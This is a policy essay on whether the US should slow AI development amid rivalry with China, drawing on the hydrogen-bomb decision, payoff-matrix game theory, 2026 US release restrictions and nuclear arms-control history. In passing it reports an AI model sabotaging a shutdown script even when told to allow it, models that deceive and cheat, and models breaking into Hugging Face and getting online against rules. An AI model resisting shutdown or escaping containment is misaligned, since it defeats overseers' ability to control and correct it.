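Hawks can also answer that policy affects how long a lead lasts. Dodge and Hochberg think the Western advantage in chips and chipmaking tools could last up to ten years if governments enforced export controls properly. Even a short lead might be enough if the leader's AI speeds up its own development, or if the leader can use it to do something the rival can't undo, such as disabling the rival's nuclear forces. Nobody has shown that AI will allow this, but the worry is no longer silly after a year in which AI found thousands of unknown software flaws, as well as weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

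If leads in AI last only months, the United States would lose little by giving one up, and a Chinese lead would not be a disaster either. Bessent's warning makes sense only if leads last longer or if China would use a short lead ruthlessly.

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 was a much clearer lead than anyone has in AI. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. A hawk would say that the United States had few bombs and chose not to threaten anyone with them, and that Stalin might have behaved differently with the same monopoly. That is a fair point, because the power a lead gives depends on what its holder is willing to do.

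### The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–50

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some American physicists, above all Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a much larger weapon, the "super" or hydrogen bomb. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

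The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed the effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They objected that the bomb's power had no upper limit, since its makers could always add more cheap fuel, and that using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise.

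The committee still supported atomic weapons. The same report asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. The majority relied on those weapons to answer the Soviet threat. They wrote that if the Soviet Union used a super, reprisals with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". They also thought that an American super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own. So they accepted that the Soviet Union might go ahead with a super, but denied that coming second would be a disaster.

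The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) disagreed, writing in November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb while the United States did not. The physicist Herbert York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that other supporters argued that the Soviets would eventually succeed and that holding back would make America a second-class power. Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into a decision, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, though he seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide.

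Truman made his decision on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter the same day, Truman (1950) asked the commission only to find out whether the weapon was feasible. But Truman also ordered work on the means of delivering it, as Foster later recalled in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)*. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of strategy that Truman ordered that day, quotes officials who had asked whether a feasibility study would prejudge the larger decision. It did, and by early March Truman had secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. Between the January and March orders,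 Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and spied for Moscow.

The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, after rejecting advice from another panel led by Oppenheimer to put off the test. The device was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb.

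Memoirs and archives have since shown that Truman's advisers were right about Soviet intentions. A group that included Andrei Sakharov began work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, and by the end of that year Sakharov had the main idea for the 1953 bomb. The Soviet government ordered full development in February 1950, so Truman's announcement may have sped up the programme but didn't start it. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, and carried on either way. The committee, by contrast, had thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within ten years, but it took only six.

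York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, still concluded that the committee's advice was basically correct. He reasoned that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet test before building its own weapon, without much danger in the meantime. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 atomic bombs, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union. In November 1952 it had tested an ordinary atomic bomb that was more powerful than the bomb the Soviet Union tested the following August.

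York had hindsight, but Truman couldn't know how few bombs the Soviet Union would have. American designers also found a workable design only in 1951, so a program started later might have taken longer than York assumed. Even so, the United States was three years ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and it is hard to name anything important it gained from being first.

The Soviet Union did refuse to hold back in 1950, but American restraint might still have been reasonable because the United States had something else to rely on. For the same to be true of AI, the United States would need something to protect it while China was ahead, and nuclear weapons would protect it only against an invasion.

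### Superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, questions whether being ahead makes a country safe at all. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he accepts that the American armed forces have good reasons to seek technological superiority but warns that superiority is not the same as security. It deters attacks but not accidents, and he expects new, complex and opaque technologies to cause many of them. Other countries also copy new weapons quickly, often with lower safety standards. He therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and thinks keeping a person "in the loop" offers little protection.

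On 1 March 1954, for example, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose members died. No lead over the Soviet Union could have prevented this, and the test took place because the United States was ahead.

Danzig wants the military to plan for accidents, design systems that recover from failure, and help its opponents avoid accidents too. He doesn't conclude that the United States should slow down, but he points to a danger of going fast that supporters of racing tend to leave out.

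Abiri goes further and claims that dropping safeguards makes a country less secure. He expects it to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually to produce AI systems that nobody controls. Since capabilities spread quickly, a country that races without safeguards soon faces the same dangerous systems in other people's hands.

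Abiri also answers three arguments for racing. The first is that democracies must come first so that powerful AI reflects their values. He replies that a country with poor security would lose its AI to thieves almost at once. Second, some researchers say they need the most advanced models to learn how to make AI safe. Abiri points out that they have full access to models that already deceive and cheat, and still struggle to fix them. The third argument is that capabilities favour whoever develops them first while safety discoveries help everyone, so a careful country pays for research its rivals use for free. He replies that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. This is his weakest reply, because chemical weapons never had a mass commercial market like the one for AI.

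A hawk could accept much of this argument, because Abiri defends safety rules, not slower frontier development. A government could test every model strictly and still tell companies to go as fast as the tests allow. Abiri's point about theft is mainly a reason to guard the models better.

Dodge and Hochberg would answer Danzig that accidents will happen whoever is ahead, and that the leader is better placed to deal with them. They write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one." Their answer to Abiri is that the United States and its allies should stop the spread by denying China chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people, while developing AI as quickly as possible.

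This doesn't help if the danger is the AI itself, and some of Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence concerns that danger. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. (According to a note at the end of the article, Claude wrote most of the section containing this example.) Dodge and Hochberg take the result as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but o3 was an American model in American hands.

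### The choice as a formula

Whether losing the lead is worse than the risks of speed depends on four quantities. Slowing down is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in the chance of losing the lead × cost of losing it

In this example with invented numbers, two people apply the formula correctly and disagree. Both set the harm from a catastrophe at 100.

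| | Fears AI more | Fears China more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 3 points | 1 point |
| Cost of catastrophe | 100 | 100 |
| Rise in the chance of losing the lead | 10 points | 15 points |
| Cost of losing the lead | 20 | 40 |
| Expected gain from slowing | 3 | 1 |
| Expected loss from slowing | 2 | 6 |
| Slow down? | Yes | No |

The person who fears AI more would change sides if they rated the harm of losing the lead above 30. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" implies a rating close to 100. Slowing down would then have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more points than it raised the chance of losing the lead, and a 3-point fall does not come close to offsetting a 10-point rise. Talk of national survival can settle the question this way before anyone has estimated the other numbers.

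The national security argument doesn't rule out every slowdown. Suppose a three-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the lead by only 1 point. The delay is then worthwhile even if losing the lead is as bad as a catastrophe. So an official who takes the Chinese threat as seriously as Bessent does could still support a short delay while the lead is long.

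If China took the lead and was careless, it might cause the catastrophe itself. This danger belongs on the left of the formula, where it means that slowing down lowers the chance of catastrophe by less, or even raises it. It is easy to count the danger again as part of the harm from losing the lead, which makes slowing down look worse than it is.

### Two games

The formula treats China's behaviour as fixed, but each country's best choice depends on what the other does. Game theorists show this with payoff tables like the ones below. In each cell, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. Higher numbers are better.

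Suppose winning is safe. If one country races while the other slows down, the racer gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because neither wins clearly and both spend a lot. If both slow down, each gets 3.

| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China slows (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain that its rival would slow would still race.

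If racing endangers everyone, including the winner, each country's payoff falls by 2 points in every cell where at least one of them races.

| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The same rivalry is now what game theorists call an assurance game. If China slows, the United States now does better by slowing too (3 instead of 2). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (0 instead of −1). Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, and each country wants to slow down only if it expects the other to do so.

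If racing takes *d* points from everyone, slowing is the better choice for the United States if it believes the chance that China will slow is above 1/*d*. That threshold is 50% when *d* is 2 and 25% when *d* is 4. When *d* is 1 or less, even certainty that China will slow is not enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Two racers might also be much more dangerous than one, because each takes more risks to keep up with the other. If a race between both countries lowered each one's payoff by 4 points, while a race by one still lowered it by 2, the bottom right cell would be −2, −2. The United States would then do better by slowing down, whether or not China did. Someone who believes this should support a slowdown even without an agreement.

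The assurance game applies only if both governments believe in the danger. If Washington believes in it and Beijing thinks winning is safe, Beijing will race whatever it expects Washington to do, and in the second table Washington's best reply is to race too. In September 2026 neither government talked as if it believed in the danger. Trump said robots were not going to take over the world, and one of Qi's experts dismissed talk of runaway AI as a story companies tell to protect their own interests. As long as they think this way, evidence that convinced both governments of the danger would probably do more to slow the race than a promise from either.

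## Which restraints survive security pressure in government

The Trump administration sees AI as a race with China, but it is evidently willing to restrain the technology in some ways. President Trump refused in September 2026 to slow American AI. Three months earlier, however, his Commerce Department had forced two American models off the market, and White House officials had persuaded OpenAI to hold back the general release of a third.

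One explanation is that governments under security pressure would rather deny a technology to others than slow it at home. Keeping a model from outsiders seems to protect the country's lead, which slowing its own developers would seem to give away. If this is right, people who ask a frightened government for restraint will mostly get controls on the technology's spread, even if they asked for something else.

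### What Washington did to AI models in 2026

In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the wrong people would get hold of the model and that Anthropic didn't have enough computers to serve both more customers and the government. No law let the White House enforce the request, but Anthropic complied.

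On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final order bars its use to create compulsory licensing.

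The order slows development very little, if at all. A company can train its next model while officials examine the last one, and the 30 days can overlap with the company's own testing. The order limits early access to a chosen group, but it also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves.

Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Another American company had reported a way around the models' safeguards. That company was apparently Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

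The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards. Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so an informal restriction remained after the licence requirement ended. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases.

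The letter may also have slowed development by accident. For two weeks the licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those working in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how much research time the company lost as a result.

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI started the limited release on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

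| Measure | Did it slow development? | Did it limit who had the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request about Mythos, spring | No | Yes |
| Executive order, 2 June | Hardly | Slightly, before release |
| Export control letter, 12 June | Perhaps, by shutting out foreign staff | Yes, everyone for two weeks and most users for 19 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | No | Yes, for about 12 days |
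| Refusal to publish the review framework, from August | No | No, it hid the rules |

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to compulsory approval. OpenAI agreed to the request about GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so "voluntary" overstates how free its choice was. But a licence to release a model still mostly controls diffusion. None of these measures required a company to delay or slow the training of its next model.

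### Who decides, and what they look for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, was the main government body testing new models before release. In June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Under the order the NSA makes the central decision, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted through the Commerce Secretary.

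The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift from AI safety, such as making systems reflect human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. This shift affects which remedies officials favor, because those worried about theft or misuse of a model will want to restrict access to it, while those worried about losing control of it are more likely to consider slowing development.

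The civilian testers kept working, and by late July CAISI had published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. But cooperation with Britain suffered too. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. Restricting access this way also means fewer independent experts can find out whether a model is dangerous.

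The June letter comes close to full securitisation, because it stretched the usual limits of export control law. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. One of the two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

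Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. That gives officials a reason to prefer requests, which companies feel pressure to follow because they remember one alarming letter. A company that complies with a request has little to challenge in court.

### What secrecy removes, and what it entrenches

The administration finished its framework for reviewing AI models by early August, briefed a handful of companies and told them it would not publish the framework. People in the industry worried that companies that weren't briefed wouldn't volunteer for a process they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

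Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They include the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents.

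There are good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. If a test of hacking ability were published, attackers would learn which abilities the government worries about, and companies might prepare their models for it. But TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson also defended withholding unclassified details, saying the government would not "broadcast them to everyone".

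Companies don't have to disclose whether they took part in the reviews, so critics can't get the information they need. Those who think the reviews are too lax need to know which models passed and what the testers tried, while those who think they are too strict need to know how long they take. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

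In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Leicht expects secrecy to entrench the intelligence agencies. Once important information is classified, the agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and nobody without a clearance can show that they are wrong. They then make more of the decisions, and those decisions produce more classified information. Leicht also thinks that early access to models will tempt officials to intervene. They could hold up a model without banning it by taking longer over the tests.

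Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and wants to spread the authority to deal with them. He would keep civilian agencies involved and build up outside evaluators until they test models better than the NSA does. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published a report. An intelligence agency might have learned as much, but it probably would not have told the public.

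In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. Some did, but the arrangement never became compulsory and faded as the academic field grew. Frontier AI would be easier to control than cryptography research was, because a few companies produce it in enormous data centres and depend on the government's goodwill.

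### Exemptions for military users

Three days after the June order, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order the security agencies to make the most advanced AI models available to their staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a change in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one whose accompanying guidance had listed forbidden uses of AI. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public can't tell whether any of those bans have returned.

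Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change a model the armed forces depend on. This is sensible protection against a supplier that abandons its customer in a war, but it could also stop a developer from withdrawing a model it discovers is dangerous.

Some steering of AI survives in Trump's national security memorandum. Agencies must test their AI systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable, which military commanders would want anyway. Limits on how the armed forces may use a working system fared worse. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

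The European Union wrote its exemption into a public law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, exempted only military systems, but member governments widened the exemption during negotiations. Legislators justified the exemption partly on the ground that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state.

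The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must still follow the Act when selling to the hospitals. Security agencies may use a civilian product for their own purposes without following the Act, but their use doesn't exempt the product for everyone else.

Both governments give military users more freedom than civilian ones. In the United States, security agencies also gained influence over models meant for civilians. Europe kept civilian regulators and published rules for everyone else, which shows that a government can exempt the military without hiding the rules for the rest of the economy.

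### Companies and the security argument

Companies have long used rivalry with China to argue against rules. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train freely on copyrighted material and American ones could not.

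This explains less of what happened in 2026, because the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown and the government refused. The companies still have strong commercial reasons to go fast. Martin points in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* to their planned stock market listings and how investors might react to a slowdown. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. A company can shape rules in its own favour without mentioning China.

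National security can also be an argument against denying others access to a technology. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron said that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could switch off their models overnight. A month later, foreign customers could choose Kimi K3, a model Washington cannot switch off.

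### Three proposals in Congress

The government now lacks the power to slow AI, but Congress could grant that power. On 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it and had passed none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

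Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Leicht supported an earlier version because it relied on outside evaluators and because almost any law would make officials hesitate before improvising. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would give a legal basis to roughly what Washington did with GPT-5.6. Like that intervention, the approval requirement would apply after the company had finished the model.

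The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government slow AI development directly, by requiring limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The evaluators could see a dangerous model before it was ready for release, which matters because blocking its release would come too late to prevent an accident in training.

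The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning. The regulator would also have to choose a measure of capability, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't agree on, and could decide not to set any limit. Officials who share Bessent's view of China would probably not set one.

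If security pressure favours denial, the power to block a release should survive negotiations in Congress better than the power to limit growth. Legislators might also keep the growth limits but suspend them whenever China comes too close.

### When security concerns lead to a slowdown

AI development could still slow under a government that worries about security. One way is for people who fear for their jobs, their children or their privacy to form a coalition large enough to impose strict rules. CBS News found that most Americans expect AI to take jobs away. But the coalition would succeed only if voters cared more about these harms than about losing to China, and its rules might restrict the products people see while research continues.

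Alternatively, an accident could convince politicians that AI itself is the threat. The break-in at Hugging Face helped persuade the companies, but people can draw other lessons from such events. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for reducing the models' safeguards and failing to isolate them properly. On that view, better containment would solve the problem without slowing frontier development. If people blame terrorists or China for the next accident, they may want to develop AI faster.

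Security officials might also reach the same conclusion by their own reasoning. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one threatens the state, whoever builds it. In a related argument, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, which would discourage everyone from trying. The threat works only if spies can find the projects and each government believes its own data centres are vulnerable, since officials who think theirs are safe have a reason to race.

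Convincing officials that AI is powerful is therefore risky for anyone who wants a slowdown. Officials who think AI is just another industry may give way to public pressure. If they come to believe it will bring decisive power, they will want to get it first. They have a security reason to stop only if they also believe they couldn't control the AI once they had it.

The American government has sometimes favoured slowing research partly for security reasons. Examples are the NSA's December request to pause or confine AI research on cryptography and the July ban on federal money for the riskiest biological experiments. Both concerned narrow fields where new knowledge could seriously harm Americans once it spread, and stopping the biological work would give up little useful military power. The opening claim is more convincing if limited to technologies that officials expect to give their owner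 a large advantage.

### Evidence that would refute the claim

The American record also fits other explanations. Existing export control law let Lutnick act within days, while no statute clearly allowed anyone to limit AI training. The administration disliked regulation for economic reasons too, and might have refused a slowdown even if China had no AI industry. The EU's AI Act doesn't cap the growth of capabilities either, so perhaps slowing a profitable technology is unpopular everywhere.

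Governments under security pressure also don't always choose to keep technology from their rivals. In January 2026, the United States loosened its controls on selling AI chips to China, even though the two countries were supposedly in a race.

The claim would be wrong if the government limited domestic training for security reasons and enforced the limit for a year or more while China continued training. A single pause of a few weeks after an accident would not be enough to refute it, because governments ground aircraft after crashes without wanting less aviation. If Congress passed the growth limits and officials used them as readily as they used export controls in June, that would suggest the lack of a law had mattered more than the security pressure.

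Comparisons between governments could refute the causal part of the claim. If governments without a serious rival restrict access and refuse to slow development as often as those with one, security pressure doesn't produce the pattern. The 60 withheld pages might also contain evidence that reviewers asked companies to postpone training runs, which would mean Washington was already slowing AI in private while refusing to do so in public.

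## Agreements between rivals to hold back

If both countries stop, neither falls behind. An agreement to hold back therefore removes the fear that deters each from slowing down alone, but only if each side can detect cheating by the other in time to respond.

Suppose a country that secretly restarted its AI programme would need ten months to gain an advantage that its rival couldn't undo. If the rival discovers the programme after four months and takes three more to restart its own, it has three months to spare. If the discovery takes eight months, the rival restarts a month too late, even though its inspectors found the programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for almost 20 years.

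Before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the Center for American Progress argued that talks on pacing AI require mutual self-interest rather than trust. Self-interest will keep a country to an agreement only if it expects cheating to leave it worse off, which depends on how quickly the others would notice.

### When states accept limits

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre ask whether states want to limit a weapon and whether they could keep to the limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the balance between powers. Military value usually outweighs horror. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to their owners.

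To keep a limit, states need a clear rule, the ability to comply with it, and a way to verify what the others do. Agreements that need fewer countries also have a better chance of success. Before the First World War, European powers outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany could argue that the chlorine it released from canisters at Ypres was legal. Compliance can also fail by accident. Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities at the start of the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and each side retaliated.

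Lamberth and Scharre think an agreement's legal form matters much less than the fear that a rival will respond in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

The strongest point in favor of a pause in frontier AI is that few parties would need to agree, since the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. The biggest obstacle is that both governments expect AI to bring wealth and power. A limit on chips would be clearer than a limit on capability, because inspectors can count chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't agree on how to measure capability. Accidental violations are also likely, so an agreement that collapsed at the first breach would not last long. In September, for example, an OpenAI model got online against the company's rules.

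Lamberth and Scharre doubt that states could keep AI from spreading, because so many people can build it. But they were writing about military AI in general, much of which needs only ordinary software. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which is closer to the objects that arms control has handled before.

### Inspection that reveals too much

Arms control is rare even when it would save both countries money. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, argue that this is because inspections open enough to prove a country is complying may also reveal its weaknesses to a rival.

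After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to let United Nations inspectors search for banned weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but even without banned weapons it would have had a reason to keep them out, which was to protect its security services.

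Inspections of AI development could do similar damage. An inspector who reads a company's training code to check that it is doing only safety research will also learn its best methods, and one who walks through a data centre will learn how to sabotage it. A leader that opens its laboratories to reassure a follower may also help the follower advance faster.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to dual-use technologies in *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article in *International Organization*. They compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection of a widely integrated technology also exposes a lot of information unrelated to the agreement. Agreements are therefore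 hardest to reach when a technology is widely integrated and its military and civilian uses look alike.

The same AI data centre can serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency, and inspectors can't tell from the building which it serves. A pause on all frontier training would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what a new model was for. They would still need to distinguish training new models from running existing ones, which is why some proposals rely on chips that can't train models. Under such a pause, both countries would also give up the civilian benefits of newer models.

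### The nuclear test bans

From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal halt to nuclear testing. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, with two days' notice, and exploded dozens of bombs in about ten weeks, including the largest ever. It had obviously been preparing during the halt. The United States learned of the breach at once and answered with small underground tests within two weeks, but it was not ready to respond fully, with tests in the atmosphere, until April 1962, almost eight months after the breach.

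The three countries then tried to negotiate a complete ban. Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet government, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered no more than three. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments.

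The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout and made some experiments impossible, such as measuring the effects of a large explosion in the air, but it did little to slow warhead design. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing it, including one in Alaska in 1971 with a yield of about five megatons.

A second treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This stopped full-scale tests of the largest weapons, but designers could still test smaller ones or the first stage of a large one. The limit was hard to check. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of exceeding it, but many seismologists thought the government was misreading the signals because it allowed too little for differences in rock. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at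 its test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with better verification.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force because several of the countries that must ratify it haven't. However, it created a worldwide monitoring network that detected North Korea's first test in 2006, an explosion of less than a kiloton. Computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction remain legal, so established nuclear powers can maintain and modify their weapons. Each nuclear test ban covered roughly what the instruments of its time could detect, and weapons development continued by the methods it still allowed. Similarly, an AI treaty that limited only large training runs would probably push developers towards better algorithms and reinforcement learning.

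### The 1972 limits on missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, was more successful at slowing a technology. It let each country defend two sites against long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut that system down in 1976, after only a few months. The treaty also prohibited developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

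Each government gave up a missile defence that would have encouraged the other to build more missiles, but both still added thousands of strategic warheads over the following decade. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries fitted missiles with several. The treaty also allowed laboratory research on missile defence, and in 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that it allowed tests in space of new kinds of defence, such as lasers.

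The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no inspectors. Each side watched the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. This worked because a nationwide missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build, so satellites could spot them before they were finished. In 1983 American satellites photographed one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and dismantled it. The six-year dispute did the United States little harm because the radar never came into service.

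The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the following June.

Rivals would have much less time to catch a violation of an AI pause. The computers are already in place, a training run takes months, and a data center looks the same in overhead images whether its chips are training a model or running one.

### The shrinking response window

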